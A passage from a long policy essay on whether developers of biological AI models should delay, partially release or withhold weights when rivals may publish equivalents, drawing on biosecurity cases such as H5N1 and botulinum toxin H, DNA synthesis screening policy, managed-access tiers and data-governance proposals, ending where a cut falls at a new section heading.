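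Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that chatbots can help non-experts with laboratory work, while biological design tools could raise the worst harm anyone can do. Together, they could enable many more people to cause more serious harm. A model that was fairly safe to release when only experts could use it may become less safe as general-purpose AI improves, and nobody can recall the weights.

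A developer who says that determined attackers will get the capability anyway is usually thinking of states. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend considering everyone who might misuse a result, not only the most capable. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt roughly estimates that fewer than 25 states might take an interest in agents capable of causing a pandemic, compared with more than 1,000 extremists who might want to threaten others with such an agent and more than 1,000 people who might want to use one. He believes that most of the last group could not do original research, and that powerful states have little use for a weapon they cannot aim. If he is roughly right, a delay would hold back most of the people a developer should worry about.

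Withholding a model also delays defenders. Commey shows that, if the model is equally useful to everyone, releasing it most helps whoever would otherwise wait longest for a substitute. That could be an unskilled attacker or a small public-health laboratory. Withholding a model and giving no defenders access may slow the laboratory more than it slows a well-funded attacker.

### What the formula leaves out

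The formula treats the rival as equally likely to publish in any month, with a known average wait. Real projects take some minimum time, so a delay is worth somewhat more than the formula gives. If the rival were certain to publish in exactly two years, withholding would avert 50% of the harm instead of 41%.

Developers also don't know the average wait, and a best guess can mislead them. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that rivals will take six months on average, and a 20% chance that they will take ten years because few groups want or can afford such a model. The share averted is 15% if the developer uses only the six-month figure, but 27% if it allows for both possibilities. A small chance that no rival appears for years can therefore account for more than half of what a delay is worth.

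The formula also assumes that early release causes no extra harm after the rival publishes. But people learn to use a tool while it is public. Esvelt reports that other laboratories typically reproduce an advance in biotechnology within a year of its development, undergraduates within five, and high-school students within 12 or 13. If biological models follow the same pattern, releasing a model two years early gives less skilled users a two-year start, and some of the extra harm comes long after the rival publishes. Well-meaning users get the same start, so the benefits of early release are also larger.

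The most serious omission concerns rare catastrophes, because *h* is an average and most of it may come from an event that is very unlikely in any given year. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* that risk charts often put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same category. For an event that would kill a million people, a 0.01% chance means 100 expected deaths and a 1% chance means 10,000.

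Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, and Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 100, while moving the rival's release from six months away to two years away changes the harm averted by less than a factor of three, so an error of that size in *h* matters far more than the rival's timing.

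## What delays in publishing dangerous biology have achieved

Biologists were arguing about delayed publication long before genome models existed. In the best-known cases, a laboratory had a result that might help someone make a disease or toxin more dangerous, and its scientists, a journal or a government had to decide what to do with it. A published paper, like published model weights, cannot be taken back, but its readers still have to repeat the experiment. These cases are therefore only a rough guide to the value of delaying a model's release, and are more useful as a record of what people do during a delay.

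### Mousepox, 2001

In 2001 Australian researchers published a paper on the mousepox virus, which they had altered while looking for a way to control mouse populations. The altered virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so biosecurity specialists worried that a similar change might defeat the smallpox vaccine.

The Australian government decided that publishing was safer than keeping quiet. According to Lewis and colleagues, this was largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Like the arrival premise, this reasoning assumes that somebody else will do the same work. But a developer who says that a rival will publish anyway means that its own decision makes no difference, whereas the government thought its decision would make one, because a group that had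 read the paper would know to be careful.

The government's reasoning doesn't require full publication either. A careless laboratory needed to know that this kind of experiment could produce a virus that escapes a vaccine, and it could have learned that from a warning that left out the methods. The developer of a biological model can give a similar warning by publishing the results of its safety tests while withholding the weights.

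Other scientists disagreed about the paper. Some thought information about how someone might alter smallpox could only be dangerous. A second group at the same Australian institution argued that the result was predictable, so the team should never have tried the experiment. If the result was predictable, experts learned little from the paper, although less skilled readers may still have learned something.

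Some experts thought the paper had helped the security field. It showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox, and it prompted work on drugs as well. This was a benefit of openness, though privately briefing the right laboratories might have had the same effect. Lewis and colleagues think raising the alarm needs a stronger justification here than for most findings, because the worst outcome, a release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, would threaten civilisation.

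### H5N1 influenza, 2011 to 2012

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but when Lewis and colleagues were writing, it had killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections since 2003. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had independently reached the same general conclusion with a different type of experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

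That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the methods. Researchers who needed the full details were supposed to get them privately, but nobody set up a working system for this. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to pause experiments of this kind, and governments, the World Health Organization and professional societies met to discuss what to do. The Dutch government tried to use export controls. At the end of March the board reversed its advice after reading revised versions of the papers. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

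The delay of four to six months mainly changed the rules for future research. The US government introduced new policies for vetting such experiments before funding them, and the pause in research lasted until early 2013. But nobody had made publication wait for a vaccine, a drug or a better surveillance system, so the world was about as well prepared in June as in December.

Supporters of publication argued that surveillance teams needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry, in which case the delay held up a defence. Opponents believed that publication would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a damaging strain. If so, the delay postponed the danger by a few months without reducing it. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument largely unresolved. A similar one began in 2024 over research on H5N1 in cattle.

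The dispute also gave the findings far more publicity than two virology papers would normally get. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public row over whether to release something reveals to would-be attackers which approaches experts fear most. They cite al-Qaeda, which began its biological weapons programme in response to American concern about bioterrorism. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* puts more weight on the Western scientific literature, which al-Qaeda's deputy leader had studied before he started the programme. The programme never produced the large-scale weapon he wanted. The two explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that a delay works best when few people know about it.

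The H5N1 case supports the premise that someone else will soon produce the same result better than any other case in biology. Two laboratories on different continents had similar results in the same year, and if Fouchier alone had held back, Kawaoka's paper would soon have made the general finding public. Even so, both groups delayed publication. They had submitted their papers to journals willing to listen to the same board, and the US government had funded the research. Delay therefore wasn't pointless despite the close rival, because someone was in a position to ask both groups to wait.

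Developers of biological models have nobody in that position. The board is now less able to help because it stopped offering scientists technical assistance with complex cases after the H5N1 controversy, according to work that the *Living Framework* cites.

### Botulinum toxin H, 2013

In 2013 scientists who diagnosed botulism in infants reported what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years. In their tests, the antitoxins for the seven known types did not neutralise it. They published two papers in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* but asked to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence, which authors normally have to put in a public database. Because no antitoxin was available, the journal agreed to let them withhold the sequence until somebody developed one.

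Other laboratories later received samples of the bacterium, tested them, and found that an existing antitoxin did work. The toxin was also less different from the known types than the first papers had suggested. The laboratories published their results in 2016, so for more than two years the public record described a toxin with no treatment.

On one reading, the scientists were properly cautious. They believed they had found a lethal toxin with no antidote, and putting its sequence in a public database would have made the toxin easier for a malicious person to obtain. They told the world that the toxin existed, withheld only the most sensitive detail, and set a condition for releasing it, which they could not have known was already met.

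The second reading is that withholding the sequence obstructed the work that would have made it safe to publish. Lewis and colleagues point out that few groups could develop an antitoxin without the sequence. A commentary published with the later results argued that scientists have a duty to let others counter a potential harm, and that it is unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Lewis and colleagues also doubt that the toxin was a plausible weapon of mass casualties, because past weapons programmes struggled to spread even very lethal toxins. They think the benefits of at least limited disclosure may have outweighed the risks.

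Both readings are partly right, because they concern different audiences. Keeping the sequence out of a public database was reasonable given what the discoverers believed, but letting so few specialists examine the toxin early on was a mistake. The journal had made publication depend on an antitoxin, while many of the people who could have made or tested one lacked what they needed. In the delay formula, secrecy lowered the rate at which defences improved.

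A developer who withholds a biological model because it seems dangerous could make the same mistake. If outsiders cannot test the model, they cannot find out whether it is more or less dangerous than its developer thinks.

### Warning defenders before publishing

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team, published a paper in *Science* showing that the software DNA manufacturers use to screen orders could miss some harmful proteins rewritten by AI design tools. The team had started work two years earlier and had privately warned the screening companies and government officials. Together they spent about ten months studying the problem and updating the software. The researchers posted a preliminary version of the paper in December 2024, about four months after finishing this work. The most sensitive data and code are still not public. An independent biosecurity organisation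 reviews requests for them under an arrangement with no fixed end date.

Unlike the botulinum scientists, the Microsoft team gave the details early to the people who could fix the problem. Those people could also fix the problem quickly, because it was in software.

A recent case from cryptography has the same pattern. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both reported the weaknesses to the US government but withheld their methods, although each could have argued that this was pointless because a rival had made similar discoveries. They also acknowledge that other countries have capable laboratories. Replacement standards without these weaknesses already exist, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them in the first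 half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They disclosed enough to give other organisations a reason to hurry. In July, Anthropic had described two other cryptographic attacks in detail in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but those attacks did not affect any system in use, so nobody needed time to replace anything.

### When a delay helps

A delay is most likely to help when there is a defence to put in place, a date by which it should be ready, and someone working on it.

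| Case | Defence that the delay was for | Planned end of the delay | Who was working on the defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 | None | None | Nobody in particular | Full publication after four to six months, with new rules for later research |
| Botulinum toxin H | An antitoxin | When one existed | Few groups, because most lacked the sequence | Other laboratories found that an existing antitoxin worked |
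| AI-designed proteins and DNA screening | A software update | When the update was ready | Screening companies and the researchers | Publication after the update, with some details still private |
| Weaknesses in encryption | A move to newer standards | First half of 2027 for the two companies | Both companies and the US government | Under way |

The date stops a temporary delay from becoming permanent by default. A developer can also compare it with its forecast of a rival's release. If screening companies need four months and the rival is probably a year away, a four-month delay has little downside and will probably work, but if they need three years, the rival will probably publish first.

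Delaying publication until a condition is met, instead of until a set date, can also work. It did for the screening software, but it works only if the people who have to meet the condition have access to what they need, and in the botulinum toxin case they mostly didn't.

The two delays with the clearest plans were both meant to allow changes to computer systems, though one of those systems screens DNA. This fits Teran's judgement that biological weaknesses are "drastically harder to patch" than software weaknesses.

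Delays can also help before the research starts. Lewis and colleagues recommend deciding how to handle a hazardous result before anyone produces it. Fouchier's case shows why, because he had already described his work at a conference when the board began its review. The developer of a large genome model could contact screening companies during training so that it has less to wait for afterwards.

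These cases probably make secrecy look less successful than it is, because people hear about a withheld result mainly when the withholding fails or causes an argument. David Franz, a former commander of the US Army's infectious disease institute, recalled that scientists there accidentally made a treatment-resistant virus in the 1990s, destroyed it and never published. In the early 2000s the genome scientist Harold Garner thought of a way to mark laboratory strains so investigators could trace them, but worried that publishing it would help people avoid detection. He described it to a few government agencies and did not circulate it widely. Both men told their stories years later, and others presumably never have. But a result that stays secret may have been harmless, or useless to the agencies that received it, so these stories don't prove that secrecy prevented any harm.

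### DNA screening as something to wait for

A short delay is best suited to improving DNA synthesis screening. A design produced by a biological model is only a file until somebody makes the DNA, and many laboratories buy their DNA from commercial suppliers. Better screening would therefore reduce the harm from many models, including those released by rivals.

Nucleic acid screening has developed slowly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers used it voluntarily. The federal government made screening a condition of research funding in April 2024, but an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace those rules, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework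 for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records.

The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026, which NTI notes was 15 months after the order's deadline. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027. Dates for defences can be as unreliable as forecasts about rivals. A developer who had timed a release to the order's deadline would have had to choose between waiting more than a year longer and releasing without the defence.

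The new policy is much stricter than the old one. The earlier rules relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening services and check that the services meet them, and the health department will publish a list of qualifying suppliers. Those suppliers must report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will have to block any job that an approved screening service has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

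The policy specifies a defence, a date and a responsible agency, though NIST's funding remains uncertain and a future administration could change the policy. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt told *Science* that the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but that some of its key wording was still vague and universities' biosafety staff would face a heavy workload.

The policy binds only federally funded buyers, so a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. It also competes on price with suppliers that screen. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone.

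Congress could close this gap by passing the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (S.3741). Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The sponsors describe screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader biosecurity system.

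The bill has wide support but has not become law. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American synthetic DNA companies signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A related House bill followed on 31 August and is also in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). If the bills do not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills, Congress to pass the combined bill early in the next session, and the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year after that.

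Even on NTI's timetable, screening for every American buyer would not arrive before about spring 2028. A developer that withheld a model from December 2026 until March 2028 would have an 8% chance of no rival publishing an equivalent in that time if rivals took six months on average, and a 54% chance if they took two years. Waiting for the federal policy in October 2027 is more likely to end before a rival publishes than waiting for the law, and a developer facing a close rival might wait only for particular screening companies to test their software.

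American rules would not cover every supplier, although Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. They also want governments to limit what they disclose so that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Some secrecy would therefore continue even after screening was in place.

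Better screening coverage won't help much if the software misses what a new model can design. Teran reports doubts about the Senate bill because it relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, and AI tools may produce harmful sequences that don't resemble those. Analysts have proposed screening sequences by their function instead. NTI wants NIST to test screening services against AI-designed sequences, which requires access to models that can produce them. A developer withholding a model could provide that access under supervision, as the Microsoft team did for its findings.

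Screening also cannot stop people who make dangerous pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall told *Science* that screening is only one tool among many, and called for more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for a pandemic. Those defences would also help against natural outbreaks, but none has a completion date that a developer could plan a release around.

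## Whether releasing part of a model is a workable middle course

A developer who waited for better vaccines or better-prepared hospitals might have to withhold a model indefinitely. Releasing part of it would let scientists start using it in the meantime. The partial-release premise is that withholding the rest adds little safety. Whether that is true depends on what the developer withholds and from whom.

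| Option | What the developer keeps back | Who goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller version | The weights of the strongest version | Anyone who wants to run or alter the strongest version themselves |
| Data exclusion | Abilities that depend on hazardous sequences | Everyone, including virologists |
| Weights without training code | The means of retraining the model from scratch | Competitors, and scientists who study how models learn |
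| Hosted service | All the weights | People who need to alter the model or run it privately |
| Weights on request | The weights, until the developer approves a user | People who fail the check or won't take it |
| Managed access by level of risk | More for riskier models | Users who can't show an affiliation, a reason or a project |

Publishing the weights without the training code does little for safety. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) point out that the weights and the code that runs them make up the fully trained model, so anyone who has both has all its abilities. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 without its training code, which mainly hindered people who wanted to build new versions.

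A developer can withhold the weights but publish the code and data, which still lets reviewers judge the method. This protects the public only while training the model costs more than likely misusers can afford, so it works better for a model as expensive to train as Evo 2 than for one as cheap as Boltz-1.

### How EvolutionaryScale divided ESM3

EvolutionaryScale combined three of these options. It published only the smallest of ESM3's three versions and kept the other two on its own servers. At launch, it said it would give early access to applicants whose work might do the most for science and the world. In January 2025 it opened a free, temporary preview of some of its models to scientists in universities and industry.

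For the version it published, EvolutionaryScale also removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on the US Department of Agriculture's list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. It filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. The model was still trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins.

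Rivera reports that the exclusions did not significantly change the model's general performance but made it much worse at predicting viral fitness, which here means how well a virus's proteins still work after a mutation. EvolutionaryScale had also trained an unfiltered model of the same size, so the drop can be attributed to the missing data rather than to the model's smaller size.

The licence allows only non-commercial use. It prohibits using the model for drug development, offering it as a hosted service, or training a similar model on its output, even for non-commercial purposes. Users must log in and accept these terms before they download the weights, but they may then share the model with other non-commercial users. The terms protect EvolutionaryScale from competitors but would not deter misuse, so any gain in safety comes from the model's smaller size and the missing data.

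Excluding viral data also makes a model less useful for defense against viruses. EvolutionaryScale itself cites work by BioNTech and InstaDeep, which used an earlier ESM model to flag all 16 COVID variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A model trained without viral data is a poor starting point for such a warning system.

### What Evo 2 lost when its developers excluded viruses

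The Arc Institute published the weights of every version of Evo 2. For safety, it relied on leaving out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, such as humans, other animals and plants). Brixi and colleagues wanted to keep an openly shared model from spreading the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. They had excluded the same viruses from the first Evo. For Evo 2, they also worked with biosecurity experts who had written about the first model's risks.

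The developers then tested whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 had high perplexity on the excluded genomes, meaning it predicted the next letter of DNA poorly. The developers also compared its scores for mutated proteins with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked. Evo 2 was competitive with the best protein language models on bacterial and human proteins, but its scores did not correlate with the measurements for proteins from viruses that infect humans.

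Epoch AI warns, as Brixi and colleagues also acknowledge, that further training can restore excluded abilities once a model's weights are public.

Data exclusion therefore makes misuse harder but does not stop a capable user. To get around it, that user needs suitable data, computing power and enough expertise to judge the results. Someone who can only run the model as published gets no help with the excluded viruses, so exclusion, like a delay, protects best against less skilled users. Rivera supports exclusion where appropriate but would not make it the main safeguard.

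### Partial release when a rival is close

Until an equivalent model is fully public, a partial release can prevent some of the harm while giving scientists some of the benefits. Restricting one model cannot stop a rival from publishing another, and once an equivalent is fully public, checking the users of the original protects almost nobody.

The delay formula can be adapted to compare partial with full release. As before, *h* and *b* are the yearly harm and benefit of full release, *d* is the rate at which both fade, and *m* is the rate at which a rival's release arrives. Suppose a partial release prevents a share *r* of the harm and gives up a share *q* of the benefit. Its advantage over full release is:

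(*rh* − *qb*)/(*m* + *d*)

Suppose the benefits start at three units a year and the harms at two, and both halve every two years. Suppose also that a hosted service prevents 60% of the harms and gives up 20% of the benefits. The service is then better than full release by 0.26 units if the rival takes six months on average, and by 0.71 units if the rival takes two years. If the service gives up half the benefits instead, full release is better in both cases.

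As with the choice between releasing and withholding, the rival's speed affects only how much better one option is than the other. A developer therefore can't reject partial release just because a rival is close. It has to argue that the restriction would harm scientists more than it would protect the public, and that argument doesn't depend on rivals.

If a rival is close to releasing a similar model, a few months of protection may not justify the expense of building a hosted service and a system for checking users. Leaving sequences out of the training data adds much less to the cost of a model, but the developer has to do it before training starts.

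Restrictions can also lead rivals to release their own models sooner. If the hosted service in the example cut the average wait for a rival's release from two years to one, its advantage over full release would shrink from 0.71 units to 0.45. The service would still be the better option, but a developer has good reason to choose a restriction that leaves few legitimate users wanting a copy of the model.

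### Which restrictions create demand for a copy

Excluding data probably creates the least demand for what is withheld, because most users never need the missing ability. It can also protect people even after a rival publishes, if the rival leaves out the same data. Carbon-X's developers left that data out, so their model isn't equivalent to an unfiltered one in the harm it could enable. But other groups have published models trained partly on data from human pathogens, so a developer can't assume that its rivals will exclude such data.

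A smaller version satisfies people whose problems it can solve. Drug companies can't use the small ESM3 because of its licence, and it doesn't help scientists with hard design problems. Some of these companies and scientists could use the larger versions on EvolutionaryScale's servers. That access may help explain why nobody has matched the full ESM3, but the cost of training it may explain this equally well.

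A hosted service suits people who only want answers from a model, but it frustrates those who need to fine-tune the model, build it into other software or keep their research confidential. This group is large because fine-tuning is so common. Carter and Butchello note, however, that some hosted services let users fine-tune a model with their own data without giving them the weights. Few developers have relied on hosting alone. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database are available solely through a programming interface, which lets a user's software send requests to the developer's servers.

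Giving out weights on request satisfies more users, but only those the developer approves. DeepMind's request form for AlphaFold 3 excluded companies, which had already begun to build or fund copies. The method also fails if one approved user publishes the weights. For riskier models, Carter and Butchello recommend licences that forbid sharing, perhaps signed rather than accepted with a click. They also suggest letting approved users work with the weights on a secure computer system that prevents downloads.

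### Managed access by level of risk

Carter and Butchello's framework sets restrictions on each model according to its risk. It assigns the model to one of four levels, which determine who can have the complete model and who can use a hosted version. They based the framework on six case studies, interviews with 15 specialists and a workshop in September 2025.

| Risk level | Example | Who can have the complete model | Who can use a hosted version |
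|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs one type of gene-therapy virus and is unlikely to work for others | As at level 2, with a reason for needing the model | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation |
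| 4, high | A model that learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes and that its developers validated with new laboratory data | As at level 2, with a specific project that requires the model | As at level 2, with a reason for needing the model |

The checks for a hosted version are lighter because the developer can monitor use and keep any safeguards in place. Even a count of each user's requests can reveal unusual activity.

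For the complete model at level 2, the developer confirms the user's affiliation and either an email address or a phone number. At level 3 it might also hold a video call or check a government identity document, and look for evidence of scientific work, such as publications. At level 4 it verifies the project, for instance by asking for grant documents or contacting a colleague. DNA suppliers often go further when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, and ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

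Carter and Butchello do not assign Evo 2 a level, but it resembles their level 2 example, and its working bacteriophage designs might put it higher. Under the framework, the Arc Institute would at least have checked users' affiliations before letting them download the weights. Many interviewees thought such registration could reduce risk without burdening users much, although laboratories with high staff turnover might struggle to maintain it.

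Training on new experimental data instead of public data is one factor that raises a model's risk level. Models trained this way are also the hardest for rivals to copy, because rivals lack the data. Restrictions on the riskiest models may therefore last longest, contrary to what the "someone else will release it" argument implies.

The framework is still provisional. In September 2025, four months before the framework appeared, Rivera argued that managed access was not appropriate for current biological models because nobody had defined which abilities were dangerous enough to restrict. Carter and Butchello offer examples and a list of misuse scenarios, but they accept that there is no established way to measure a model's risk. The framework is also subject to the unilateralist's curse, because developers would assign their own levels.

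Screening what people ask a model to do is not yet a reliable alternative to checking who they are. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that software cannot reliably predict what a new protein will do, so filters will miss new threats. It proposes three tiers of user checks, modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering.

Checks on users can fail too. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted cybersecurity partners, and Teran notes that reports of unauthorised access followed within days. The developer of a hosted model can at least close an intruder's account.

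### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI uses managed access for GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced on 16 April that access would be limited to approved organisations in the United States, and named Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the early customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported the launch alongside researchers' warnings that someone could misuse models trained on biological data to design dangerous pathogens.

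According to OpenAI's *Request access* page, an organisation applying for the preview had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse by insiders, and name a person responsible for safety. The person submitting the application also had to pass a government identity check.

OpenAI has since widened access in stages, and on 11 September it opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for more advanced biology and requires separate approval. Only some organisations in the Research tier can use the newest model. Anyone can use a free add-on that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

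OpenAI lets drug companies use GPT-Rosalind, whereas DeepMind barred them from AlphaFold 3. Drug companies did the most to create demand for open copies, so giving them access should weaken one motive for building an open version of GPT-Rosalind, though companies that want to run or alter a model privately still have a reason to build one. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep the model on its servers, and it has paying customers and staff to run the checks. A university group with a new genome model usually lacks both the customers and the staff.

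### Researchers in poorer institutions

Sceptics of managed access object that it favours scientists who already have the most resources. Carter and Butchello accept that tests of legitimacy are often biased against new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in the Global South. Rivera adds that developers aren't necessarily equipped to decide whom to trust. Some scientists may also be afraid to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

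GPT-Rosalind supports part of the objection. OpenAI has a plan with free places for academic laboratories, but only at American universities. A laboratory elsewhere has to apply through an organisation with a business agreement. Amgen can also meet requirements such as advanced security systems and controls on insiders much more easily than a small public-health laboratory can.

Carter and Butchello reply that open weights aren't accessible to everyone either. A laboratory without powerful processors or programmers may be unable to run a large model even if the download is free, whereas a hosted service supplies the computing and is easier to use. This is a good answer for scientists who only need to run the model, if the service is free or cheap. It is weaker for those who want to adapt a model to a local disease, unless the service allows fine-tuning.

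Better checks could remove some of the burden. Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, with a person instead of a program judging unusual applications. Rivera points to All of Us, an American health research programme that gives scientists access to sensitive genetic data. Their institution signs an agreement, and they complete training and pass a test. After that, they can start new projects without applying for access again, although they must describe each one. The programme also provides cloud computing.

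Hosting models costs money, and Carter and Butchello want funders to offer it to developers cheaply or for free. Rivera suggests that the US Department of Energy's laboratories host any future models that need restricting. However, foreign scientists may be reluctant to use a US government service. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, has committed to an equitable platform for its own biological tools.

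Money would not remove the professional incentive to publish everything. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees writes that these committees took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement, and that most still would not give similar credit for a managed release. Universities could change this at little cost. Until they do, a young scientist who restricts a model may have a weaker case for promotion.

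### Controlling new hazardous data

If a developer restricts its own model, its rivals can still train another. Restricting the data needed to train a dangerous model could slow all of them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposed such restrictions. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

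*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which classify data by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
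| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new species or escape detection | Accreditation of each user's identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance, with the strictest security |

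At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. British health researchers already use such systems for patient records. Developers who trained a model there on highly hazardous data could not export its weights. A rival bound by the same rules could not publish its weights either, so neither developer could justify a release by arguing that the other would release its model anyway.

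The proposal relies on data being harder to obtain than code or computing power, as it was for groups trying to match models trained on private data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will continue to need large datasets. Controls on data would also make filtering harder to undo, because people who downloaded a filtered model would struggle to obtain the data its developers had left out. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore argue that controlling a small amount of data could make it safer to release models openly.

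Light controls do not necessarily deter scientists. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Epoch AI found 38 models whose developers had used it, making it the fourth most common source of training data. The higher BDLs would impose a much heavier burden, and Rivera warns that data linking a virus's genome to the disease it causes are also essential for vaccines and treatments. Well-funded groups might avoid the limits by producing their own data, although the BDL proposal would cover those data too.

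The rules would apply only to new data. Many viral genomes are already public, and later controls can't change that. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most worrying abilities depend on laboratory measurements of what viruses do, as well as on their sequences. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They accept that they would have to revise the levels if larger models get much better at this, because the controls would then achieve less.

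They want Congress to create an independent board to write the rules, with fixed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would cover companies as well as scientists with government grants. If Congress is slow, the National Institutes of Health could start with the research it funds. The board would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, because rapid sharing saves lives. Developers could then also train models on those data, and reimposing the restrictions afterwards would not remove copies already made.

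Other countries would eventually have to adopt similar rules, since a single unrestricted database abroad could supply everyone, but the United States could still achieve something by acting first. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with Jassi Pannu and Doni Bloomfield, who helped write the proposal, argues that the United States should lead because most of the data at the higher levels come from there. American rules would therefore also slow foreign laboratories that rely on those data, at least until they produced their own.

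## Whether it is right to release a model because someone else would

Until governments adopt such rules, a developer may occasionally find that all five premises are true. In that case, a rival will soon publish an equally dangerous model whatever the developer does, and neither a delay nor a partial release would make people much safer. The moral question of whether the developer may then publish arises only if the world would be better off with nobody publishing the model. A developer who thinks the model does more good than harm can say so without mentioning rivals.

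### Glover's weapons scientist

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he refused. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same, because somebody will always take such work.

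Most people would not excuse a hired killer because someone else would have done the job. But Glover finds this excuse hard to refute if acts are judged by their consequences. He concludes that an act's consequences do not make it wrong if it makes no difference to the outcome, even after counting side effects. But he thinks people often mistake a small difference for none.

One way they do this is by comparing an act with the size of the whole problem. A donation that saves one person from starving barely changes a famine, but it matters as much as saving one person anywhere else. A developer makes the same mistake if it dismisses a delay for averting only a small share of the harm, since that share may still be many lives. Even if the fourth and fifth premises are true, withholding the model gains little safety rather than none, so the developer still makes a small difference.

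### The bandits and the beans

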